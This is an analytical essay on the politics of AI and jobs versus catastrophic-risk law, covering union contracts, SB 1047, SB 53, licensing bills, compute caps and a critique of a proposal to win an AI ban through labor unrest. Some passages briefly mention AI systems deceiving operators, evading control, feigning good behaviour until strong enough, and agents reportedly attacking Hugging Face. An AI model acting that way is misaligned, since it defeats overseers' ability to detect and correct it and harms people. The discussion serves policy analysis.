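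The writers' 2026 contract is weaker on AI. According to the guild's summary, it keeps the 2023 protections and adds that companies must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system (WGA). The guild can then ask for a discussion, which may cover payment for writers, but it can't block the deal, and the company doesn't have to pay writers anything. The summary describes the guild's health fund as a key focus of the negotiations, so even writers who had struck over AI three years earlier had other pressing worries.

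Members approved both 2026 contracts by about nine to one. Both run until the middle of 2030, four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time to keep the same AI terms. The contracts bind only the studios, so creative workers need legislation to influence AI developers.

### What SB 1047 required

Hollywood's first organized campaign for a law on catastrophic AI risk concerned SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Variety reported that no such models existed yet. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to do the following:

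- **Before training,** write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and misuse, and make sure it could shut the model down completely.
- **Before release,** test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and keep it off the market if the risk was unreasonable.
- **Every year from 2026,** hire an independent auditor to check that it was complying.
- **After a safety incident,** report it to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

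Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and similar losses from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. If a violation hurt someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one.

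The bill did not protect performers or address consent, likeness, copyright or actors' pay, and it mentioned deepfakes only in a summary of existing law. A company could have spent $60 million on a video model that replaced every extra in Hollywood without taking on any of the bill's safety duties, because the model would have cost too little to qualify. A company with a larger model would have had to check that it couldn't help anyone build a weapon, but could then have sold it to any studio. The bill did give unions a role in a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster, but only if the legislature provided the money.

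*Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*, an article by Crimmins, says in its subheading that the bill "would further limit deepfakes". The bill would not have done this, so an actor who supported it for that reason would have misunderstood it.

### Why Hollywood supported it

SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate over SB 1047 while the bill was before the legislature. On September 9 the union's lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that people had used AI to make fake pornographic images of its members. He argued that policymakers had a responsibility to "protect our members and the public" and called the bill "a measured first step". The letter also described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024).

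Gusman's argument has a gap. Fake pornography shows that AI tools already hurt people and that existing safeguards don't prevent it, which is a reason to distrust the industry with more powerful systems, but it doesn't show that any model could help someone make a virus. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, gave Variety a similar reason for supporting the bill, that "we have experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI". He also liked that the bill covered only very powerful and expensive systems.

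Two weeks later, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published their own letter to Newsom. They wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). They thanked him for signing two other bills that protected performers, then told him that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it’s about protecting everyone." The letter was more candid than most job-loss appeals because it made clear that the bill was not meant to save actors' jobs.

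Bennett's explanation is some evidence that concern about AI in one's own industry can carry over to catastrophic risk. The union had spent years on AI in its industry, and says that experience led it to support SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes. The Verge counted 18 other AI bills that the union was tracking, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and described SB 1047 as the first bill the union had backed that didn't directly concern its industry. But Gusman and Bennett didn't mention layoffs in the passages that reporters quoted. They talked about sexual abuse and stolen likenesses, which make people angry in a different way from losing work.

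Hollywood's other unions also had reason to fear for their members' jobs, but they stayed out of the fight over SB 1047. The Writers Guild had gone on strike over AI in the same year as the actors, yet it did not write to Newsom about the bill as the actors' union did. This suggests that fear for creative work is not enough to make a union campaign against catastrophic risk.

Some supporters didn't share the safety movement's main fear either. In a video backing the bill, the comedian Adam Conover said that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Like McCoy, he objected mainly to who was in charge. Conover's support helps a campaigner who needs signatures, but it doesn't show that he has come to fear extinction.

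### What Newsom signed and what he vetoed

In mid-September 2024 Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters and signed the two bills the union cared about most. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them, and the other protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. On September 29 he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that AI posed real threats but that the bill wasn't the best way to protect the public from them.

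The stars had used most of their influence. Many had supported Newsom against the 2021 recall, and the director J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. "We voted for you," they reminded him. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and Newsom had said that he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI. He had also told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome of a bill like this depends on how persuasive "the last person on the call was". His veto shows that famous supporters may not be enough to get a bill signed, but one case can't establish that they make no difference.

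Before the veto, a person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected that he had signed the replica bills with fanfare so that the public would think he had done everything artists wanted on AI. Whatever his motive, he could give performers most of what they had asked for and still refuse the safety campaigners. The performers got two laws while the safety campaigners got none, which is the reverse of the usual worry about the job-loss appeal, that workers support someone else's cause and get nothing back. But the performers owed those laws to their union's lobbying and strike, and would have had them without SB 1047.

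Newsom also signed AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose whether they train models on copyrighted work. It doesn't require them to reveal everything they used or pay anyone for it. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists who design the look of films and video games, was a key supporter. "It’s very general, but it’s a start," Deana Igelsrud, the association's policy advocate, told Variety.

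### Creative workers after the veto

SB 1047's sponsors counted more than 180 artists among its supporters by the day of the veto, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Three weeks later, thousands of artists, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actress Julianne Moore, signed a letter protesting against the unlicensed use of their work to train AI (Associated Press, 2024). More than 200 musicians had already signed a letter that spring about AI's infringement on the arts (Fortune, 2024). Different groups organized these letters, one of them for a single state's governor, so the numbers aren't a fair test of what artists care about. Still, campaigners will probably find many more artists who are angry about training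 data than about biological weapons.

SAG-AFTRA has nevertheless taken a stronger position on catastrophic risk since 2024, when it supported SB 1047. That bill would have let companies build models of any power if they took reasonable care. In 2026, the union backed a ban on superintelligence by signing the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. But a synthetic actor can look and sound convincing without superintelligence, so the members' protection would still depend on how an arbitrator interprets "significant additional value".

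### Two meanings of "licensing"

Creative workers and AI safety advocates can both demand licensing but want different things. To an artist, a license is permission to use her work, usually in return for payment. In The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection*, the signatories say that AI companies should obey the law by "negotiating appropriate licenses with copyright holders". SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called for "strong guardrails around licensing" of voices and likenesses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). A safety advocate may instead mean government permission to train or release a model.

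Suppose a company plans to spend $300 million training a model, and pays another $40 million to studios, publishers and performers, all of whom consent. If it then trains the model without permission from any government, and never checks whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent, paying the artists has not made the public any safer.

A rival could get a government permit by passing an agency's tests on weapons and cyberattacks, even if it had trained its model on 50,000 novels and every episode of a popular sitcom without paying for any of them. It would have done what the safety advocate asked, but the writers could only sue. Because "license" can mean either a government permit or permission to use copyrighted work, both companies could truthfully tell a reporter that they have one.

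Paying artists may not make AI development expensive enough to slow it much. In the example, it adds about 13% to the cost, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one. Withholding creative work wouldn't do much to prevent the worst misuse either, because a model learns more about nerve agents from chemistry papers than from television scripts.

Payment could give artists a reason to want more training. If the Writers Guild uses its new right to a discussion to win writers a share of licensing fees, each new model trained on their scripts could bring them income, and a pause in training would stop that income. They would then be in much the same position as the electricians who build data centers. A pause would also not help writers who want payment for work already used to train existing models.

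## What compute thresholds and licensing would do for jobs

The actors and directors who supported SB 1047 told Newsom that it wasn't meant to protect artists. Most later laws and bills on frontier AI would do just as little to protect other workers' jobs. They regulate the companies that train models, so a company that buys a model can still replace its staff with it.

Lawmakers usually use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under a compute threshold, developers have legal duties if they train a model with more than a set amount of compute. A compute cap is stricter and prohibits training above a set amount. Some safety advocates want developer licensing, which would require developers to get a government permit.

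### A threshold law in force

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California enacted a milder law, SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, sets out the following steps:

1. A developer trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model on more than 10^26 FLOP. Any fine-tuning it does later counts toward the total.
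2. When it releases the model, it publishes a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses.
3. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize its risk assessments for the public.
4. If something goes badly wrong, such as a loss of control that injures someone, the developer tells the state within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, it has to alert the authorities within 24 hours.

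The developer chooses its own tests, and the state doesn't have to approve the model.

No number of job losses can trigger the duty to report an incident. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If AI products put 25,000 people who each earn $40,000 a year out of work, those people would lose $1 billion in wages in the first year. But a court is unlikely to treat future wages as property, thousands of staffing decisions aren't a single incident, and the products would have done only what their buyers wanted.

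New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same compute threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeat violations. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, notes that the act doesn't cover companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models. A bank could therefore replace its whole call center with the most powerful model on sale without filing anything under the act.

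### What developer licensing would add

Congress has not passed a licensing law for AI developers. The closest bill to one is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require anyone who develops a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and the model on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

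Under the bill, the department would test how likely a model is to escape control, deceive its operators or help an enemy build weapons, then give the developer a report. The bill sets no standard a model must pass, and the department couldn't refuse permission based on the results. Within 360 days, it would recommend to Congress a permanent system that might include real licensing.

The department would also have to look for "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Supporters have promoted this to people worried about jobs. In a press release on Capitol Releases, Blumenthal promises scrutiny of threats to labor markets, and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says the country needs oversight to safeguard "our workforce". MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, welcomes the same bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal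 AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a step toward preventing existential risk.

Workers would get much less from it than people who fear extinction would. Testers can measure how well a model handles an angry customer, but the number of jobs it eliminates depends on its price, local wages and managers' decisions. Even if the department correctly predicted a million layoffs, the developer could release the model the next day. The prediction might still persuade Congress to act on unemployment.

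Two proposals from 2026 would give the government more power to stop a developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The act's licenses would go to the independent organizations that assess AI companies. Companies that only use other developers' tools would have the lightest duties, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The other proposal, a bill drafted by Senate negotiators, would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

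A full licensing agency could refuse to license a model that helped people make a virus. But the license for a model that passed review would not limit how many workers a customer could replace with it. The license might help the developer sell the model, since a company's lawyers would accept a federally approved product more readily than an untested one.

### One call center under three rules

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people in a call center and replaces 400 of them with a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP. That is 30% of the California and New York threshold, so this model creates no duties for its developer under either law. If the states lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to publish its report, but the 400 workers would still lose their jobs.

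Two years later a developer trains a better model with 3×10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold. The developer does everything the law requires, and a licensing agency tests the model and finds no serious danger. The company buys it and replaces another 300 people. If the tests took six months, those workers kept their jobs six months longer.

A cap at 10^26 FLOP would help these 300 people, because nobody could legally train the second model. It wouldn't help the first 400, because training the model that replaces them takes far less compute than the cap allows.

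| Rule | First model (3×10^25 FLOP) | Second model (3×10^26 FLOP) | Workers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Replaces 400 | Replaces 300 | 300 |
| Threshold at 10^26 | Replaces 400 | Replaces 300 after the developer publishes its reports | 300 |
| License required above 10^26 | Replaces 400 | Replaces 300 after passing its tests | 300 |
| Cap at 10^26 | Replaces 400 | Illegal to train | 600, for a time |

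The last figure is temporary because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a developer will need only 10^26 FLOP to match the second model after twelve months. It can then train an equivalent legally, and the 300 workers lose their protection. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this takes about seven months. The general formula is:

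**years of protection = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)**

A cap holds back much larger models for longer. At the same two rates, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today, ten times the cap, would fit under it in about 25 or 15 months. The cap could also erode more slowly, since researchers discover some efficiencies through large experiments that it would forbid.

A government could lower the cap every year to keep up with progress. To keep the second model three times over the limit, it would have to cut the cap after one year to about 3.3×10^25 FLOP at the slower rate of progress, or 1.7×10^25 at the faster one. The lower of these caps is less than the compute used to train the first model, so developers couldn't legally repeat that training run. But the company could keep using the copy it already had, so the 400 workers would gain nothing.

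Thresholds also become less effective as efficiency rises, because a dangerous model may eventually need too little compute to be covered by the law. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

### Whether slowing frontier AI protects later jobs

People who want to slow frontier AI can reply that the 300 workers matter as much as the 400. If each of the 300 earns $40,000 a year, a one-year delay is worth $12 million in wages, and a seven-month delay is worth $7 million. The workers could also use the time to train for other work or negotiate severance pay. Across an economy, even a short delay could be worth billions of dollars to workers.

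This reply is right about jobs that existing models can't do. It's less convincing for jobs they can do, because employers are still adopting the models already on sale. Suppose the first model could replace 400 workers at each of 100 similar companies, but only ten have bought it. The other 90 could still eliminate 36,000 jobs without anyone training a new model. Developers that couldn't build larger models would also have more engineers free to make existing ones cheaper and easier to install, and hesitant employers are often waiting for those improvements.

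A permanent ban on the most capable systems would protect more jobs in the long run than a cap with a threefold margin. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would ban systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN. This is a lower threshold than the one in FLI's 2025 statement, which applies to AI that significantly outperforms all humans. A system that only matched people could automate most office work, and the Sanders–Casar ban could cover such a system.

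If Kulveit et al. are right that people lose their power only when machines take over almost everything, this kind of ban could preserve the work that matters most. But a narrow system that only answers phones would remain legal, so call-center workers could be among the last to benefit.

### How the main policies compare

Policies that act directly on employment look very different from rules for AI developers. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) divides them into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" that reduce the harm, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week. The table compares some of these with the main proposals on frontier AI, and its last column covers weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control.

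| Policy | Effect on jobs | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | None, apart from any delay before release | Can reveal dangerous abilities, but somebody must be able to act on the results |
| Incident reports | None | Help regulators learn from failures after they happen |
| Export controls on chips | Little | Could slow foreign developers, but not American ones |
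| Developer licensing | Delays some replacement | Could be large if the agency has good tests and can refuse a license |
| Compute cap | Delays replacement by larger models | Could be large at first, but weakens as training becomes more efficient |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | Makes a policy against displacement a condition for new data centers | Slows the growth of computing, but existing data centers keep running |
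| Layoff reporting (Warner and Hawley) | Shows some of the losses, but prevents none | Very little |
| Limits on firing by AI alone, as in California's vetoed bill | Protect individuals from unfair dismissal, but a manager can still approve mass layoffs | Very little |
| Human-operator rules | Protect the jobs they cover while they last | Useful where the operator can stop a dangerous system |
| Automation taxes | Depends on the rate | Very little |
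| Retraining and income support | Help people who have lost work | May reduce unrest |

Most policies that would help workers do little to prevent catastrophe, and vice versa. But if gradual disempowerment is itself a catastrophe, rules that keep people in work help to prevent it, and human-operator rules would deserve a much better score in the last column. Campaigners who rely on Kulveit et al. therefore have a reason to fight for these rules that those who rely on Tegmark's argument about capability lack.

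The most effective way to save a job is to reserve it for people. Brookings reports that in 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, regardless of the model's size. Similar rules would be harder to enforce for call centers, because companies could move the work to another state or country. They would protect truck drivers better, because companies can't move driving in California elsewhere.

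A tax on automation would have to be very high to save a job. Suppose a call-center worker costs her employer $50,000 a year, including benefits, and the software that replaces her costs $10,000. A yearly tax of $5,000 for each eliminated job would cut the company's saving from $40,000 to $35,000, so the company would still replace her. The tax would have to be more than $40,000 a year to make her the cheaper option.

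The smaller tax could still pay for wage insurance, which Brookings mentions Anthropic has proposed. Wage insurance usually covers part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If all 400 workers went from $40,000 a year to $30,000, covering half the difference would cost $2 million a year, the same amount the tax would raise on 400 jobs.

Layoff reporting is cheaper, but it would miss many losses. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require disclosure of layoffs related to AI. A company that never replaces the people who leave could eliminate 400 jobs without laying anyone off. The reports could also include layoffs that companies blame on AI but made because they had hired too many people.

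A union could negotiate protections that the law doesn't provide, but just under 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one. Brookings has found that the workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionized. For most of these workers, legislation is the only realistic source of protection.

### The data center moratorium

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data center moratorium is the only proposal in the table that makes job protection a condition of expanding AI. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, opens with a long list of warnings, including a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

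The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of data centers that develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts if they have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware needs. Building could resume only after Congress passed laws that did the following and expressly ended the moratorium:

- **Product approval.** The federal government would review AI products before release to make sure they were "safe and effective" and didn't threaten working families, civil rights or the future of humanity.
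- **Work and wealth.** Policies would prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- **New data centers.** They couldn't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. Nearby communities could refuse them, and construction would have to create union jobs.

The bill is a serious attempt to join the two causes. A technology company that wanted to build a data center would have a reason to accept protection for workers, because it couldn't build one otherwise. The bill would also ban exports of chips and other AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder to move construction abroad.

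However, the bill leaves the most important part for workers, the "policies in place to prevent job displacement," to a later law. Those policies could be a ban on replacing people or a small retraining program. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions, since one Congress can't bind the next.

The "safe and effective" approval standard also conflicts with protecting jobs. A call-center product is effective if it answers calls as well as a person does, and companies would replace people with it for the same reason. An agency could reject the product as a threat to working families, but it would be rejecting it because it worked. Drug regulators use the same standard, and they don't reject a medicine because it would put surgeons out of work.

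In the meantime existing data centers could keep running, so the 400 call-center workers would still lose their jobs. A computing shortage might raise the price of AI, but even if the software's price doubled to $20,000 a year, the company would save $30,000 for each worker it replaced. Developers could also keep training models in the data centers they have. The moratorium would probably slow both automation and frontier AI after a few years, when companies ran short of capacity.

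*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Bernie Sanders) describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", but the bill doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version on June 24 (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

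PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (March 2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Its chances in the Senate may improve in January, but President Trump, who has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax, could veto the bill. Even some unions oppose a moratorium because their members build data centers.

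### Leicht on politics without policy

If a jobs campaign succeeds, politicians will want a jobs bill. In his post *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, Leicht argues that nobody has one ready. He thinks no mainstream politician would feel good about introducing any of the best-known proposals tomorrow.

A universal basic income would keep people fed, but it wouldn't replace the influence or sense of purpose they get from work, and the government could stop paying once they had no leverage. Most Americans opposed a basic income in 2020. Giving everyone a share of computing power might be more durable, because people could use it to earn money, but few voters would see it as a fair exchange for a job.

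Leicht likes Drago and Laine's proposal for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. But developers have strong commercial reasons to build systems that work alone, and he doubts a government could redirect them without leaving its economy with worse technology. He expects barriers to adoption, such as laws that reserve work for people, to fail as competition increases. He is probably right about call centers but less convincing about teachers, since parents can't easily send a child to a cheaper school in another country.

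By June 2026 politicians had plenty of proposals, but Brookings called them "a soup, not a plan". Leicht's more important warning still applies. If AI experts have no workable policies on jobs, politicians will get their ideas elsewhere, and the experts will lose influence over the whole debate. A safety group that warned about layoffs and then offered only a compute threshold would have no workable policy on jobs and would lose influence in the same way.

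Leicht admits that he has no perfect solution either. He suggests supporting industries that could absorb displaced workers and combining measures that are too weak or unpopular alone, such as barriers to AI adoption and incentives for AI that assists people. Safety groups could do the same by putting tests for frontier models and wage insurance in one bill. Each measure would address only one of the two concerns, dangerous models or job loss, but both sides would get something they wanted.

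### Whether everyday harms build useful institutions

Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation address the mismatch between jobs and catastrophe differently, arguing that public anger about everyday harm can lead a government to create institutions that also protect against catastrophe. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security gradually became one agenda.

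Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicide after conversations with chatbots. They say deaths like these could lead governments to require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose legal liability, increase transparency, and protect whistleblowers. A government could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems.

This is plausible for suicide. A tester can pose as a desperate teenager and see whether the chatbot encourages self-harm. If it does, the developer can correct the fault, and a regulator can delay the release until the fault is corrected. Testing for help with nerve agents requires different experts, but the regulator would already have the right to inspect a model and keep it off the market.

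Layoffs are different because they happen when the product works as intended. The call-center model could pass every test, and the better it served customers, the more workers the company could replace. An auditor would confirm that the developer had followed its safety plan. The 400 workers would have no obvious claim against a developer for selling software that worked as advertised. Of the four measures, transparency would help them most, because they might at least learn earlier what the next model could do.

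Jobs came first in Seismic's message test, but they fit its policy argument poorly. Messages about children also did well, and harm to children is a much more direct reason for testing and audits. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about chatbot-related suicides appeared in late August 2025. They acknowledge that search data is weak evidence, but it suggests that those stories made people think about regulation in a way that earlier news about layoffs had not. A campaigner who mainly wants a regulator with power over AI developers would probably do better to start with harm to children.

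Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their strategy could fail. Politicians might settle for age limits on chatbots or a symbolic ban, which would calm the public without creating a capable regulator. The industry might also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners can avoid this by presenting each harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation.

The government could respond well to job losses without regulating AI. It could help the call-center workers by expanding unemployment insurance, paying for retraining and introducing wage insurance. These programs would need benefits officers and teachers, but nobody who could tell whether a new model was able to deceive its operators. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather turn workers' anger into a demand for a ban on AI.

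## The proposal to win a ban through labor unrest

Sterri and Skjelbred, of the University of Oslo, wrote their paper as a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper by three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. *AI Survival Stories* describes four possible ways humanity could survive the development of extremely powerful AI. Scientific barriers could stop anyone from building such systems, or humanity could ban the research. If the systems are built, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that would try.

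A ban is hard to get because every country and company has a reason to keep competing to develop AI. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might change that. In one of their examples, a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, no ban follows, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. Preventing accidents can therefore make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", in which campaigners use an accident or a near miss to win a ban on dangerous research.

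Sterri and Skjelbred want a ban too, but they doubt that accidents will produce one. If a malfunction kills a few people, the company can call it a glitch and announce a repair. An accident severe enough to persuade people might be too severe to recover from. They worry most that no warning will come, because a dangerous system could behave well until it's strong enough to stop pretending. They would rather use layoffs to win a ban, because a company can't dismiss layoffs as a glitch.

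The worry about missing warnings looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. The attack hasn't produced a ban, but it horrified people in Engagious's focus groups, and Weingarten called for a pause within five months. Layoffs have so far done less to build support for a pause or ban.

### The argument in five premises

The proposal depends on all of the following:

1. AI replaces workers in many industries faster than they can find or train for other work.
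2. These workers, and others who expect to be next, become angry and blame AI.
3. Labor movements coordinate across borders to demand a global ban.
4. They demand a ban on frontier research as well as limits on AI at work.
5. Governments agree to the ban and keep enforcing it.

None of these premises involves fear of extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers to demand a freeze on AI to save their jobs, "incidentally" protecting humanity. Sherman's approach depends on his imaginary Ohio father eventually worrying about extinction, whereas this plan requires only that he be angry about work. The plan could also attract employers' organizations and small businesses that AI might ruin.

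### Why the layoffs have to come quickly

Suppose an accounting firm employs 1,000 people, of whom 40 leave every year. It can eliminate 400 jobs over ten years without dismissing anyone. If it eliminates them in one year, it has to dismiss 360 people, who will all be angry at the same time.

Sterri and Skjelbred give three reasons why a slow transition would prevent a revolt. New jobs appear in other industries, elites can calm people with small concessions, and workers who lose out may blame themselves for not learning new skills. People in Seismic's focus groups often thought it was up to them to retrain, which suggests that this tendency to self-blame is already common. A fast transition might instead convince workers that retraining is pointless, because AI will have taken the next job before they qualify for it.

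The Captain Swing riots in England support the emphasis on speed, but they also suggest that speed isn't enough. *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (Wyler, 2026) describes research on the riots by economic historians Joachim Voth and Bruno Caprettini. In August 1830, 400 farm laborers in Kent destroyed a threshing machine, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across England over two years. Parishes that had adopted the machines early were significantly more likely to have riots. There was less rioting where laborers could find other work, and the machines provoked more of it where the enclosure of land had already made people poor.

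Voth concludes that job losses must hit many people with common interests at the same time and in the same place. He told a Swiss newspaper in May 2026 that large-scale losses had not occurred and perhaps never would. He also asked what an office worker at an insurer has in common with a programmer who can retrain. Jedlička is more hopeful about organizing, because the people AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals. Both could be right, since accountants and translators might each organize very well without striking for each other.

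An experiment on political messages gives more reason to doubt the second premise. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Reading it increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. But overall, political statements about AI made people less willing to sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, and about 3% did. The most popular petition, with 52% of the signatures, combined protection for workers with promotion of AI.

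A real wave of layoffs could have a much stronger effect than reading a statement. However, Battiston and colleagues also cite research by Borwein and others in which offshoring increased support for candidates who would protect workers in a way that automation and AI didn't. Voters may find it easier to oppose foreign factories than machines.

### Why they want to ban research

A worker who has lost her job to AI would probably ask for a ban on using AI to replace people. Sterri and Skjelbred think such a ban would be "a temporary victory with weak popular support". Investors could keep funding research while trying to get around the ban or turn the public against it, and every improvement in the models would make it more tempting to lift the ban.

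For example, suppose a government bans AI from workplaces for five years and then drops the ban. Employers would get five years of progress all at once. Layoffs would be much more sudden than if each model had gone on sale when it was ready, and nobody would have learned from using the earlier ones. The models could also be dangerous by then.

These are good reasons for someone who fears extinction, but a research ban, like a compute cap, would leave existing models in use. Sterri and Skjelbred want to freeze AI where it can't "further imperil human employment", but their ban comes after mass layoffs and wouldn't reverse them.

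Past resistance to automation has also mostly concerned the use of machines rather than their development. In a published reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good examples of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry. The usual result is a delay, and the Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in England, failed. The reply's one encouraging case is New Jersey, where a law inspired by fear of automation still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. But that law only restricts who may operate the pumps and leaves companies free to develop better ones.

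A research ban would also have to last. Workers who find new jobs might lose interest in enforcing it while the danger remained. If labor movements did enforce the ban for decades, Sterri and Skjelbred worry that those movements might also stop research on making AI safe, since it could lead to systems that replace workers. In the best case they describe, unions would allow safety research until governments could safely lift the ban. But unions would still have a reason to keep the ban if a perfectly safe system could do every job.

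### Letting automation hurt people

If the plan needs fast and painful layoffs, anything that makes them slower or less painful makes the plan less likely to work. Sterri and Skjelbred draw this conclusion themselves, writing that in the short run their argument might suggest supporting faster automation and opposing policies that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. They write, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They think acceleration may be the right strategy for a considerable time because businesses have been slow to adopt AI.

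The evidence from 1830 suggests that Sterri and Skjelbred are right about the mechanism, since there was less rioting where people had other work. But a policy brief on the same research recommends preventing unrest by offering alternative work or a guaranteed minimum income. A campaigner who followed Sterri and Skjelbred would instead lobby against the accountant's wage insurance so that she became angry enough to march.

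They admit that this is "ethically dubious" but defend it on the grounds that society generally accepts the harm automation does to people. Automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run, and business ethics usually allows a company to replace workers for profit if it gives them due notice. They consider deliberately exploiting accidents morally worse and closer to terrorism.

This is a reasonable defense of an employer, but not of the campaigner. The employer wants to save money and would be just as happy if everyone he dismissed found a better job the next day. The campaigner's plan would fail if they did, because it depends on their suffering. Similarly, a landlord's right to evict a tenant who doesn't pay doesn't entitle a housing campaigner to encourage evictions so that voters get angry about rents. It is also odd for people to appeal to the technology's long-run benefits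 when they want to stop it before it delivers most of them.

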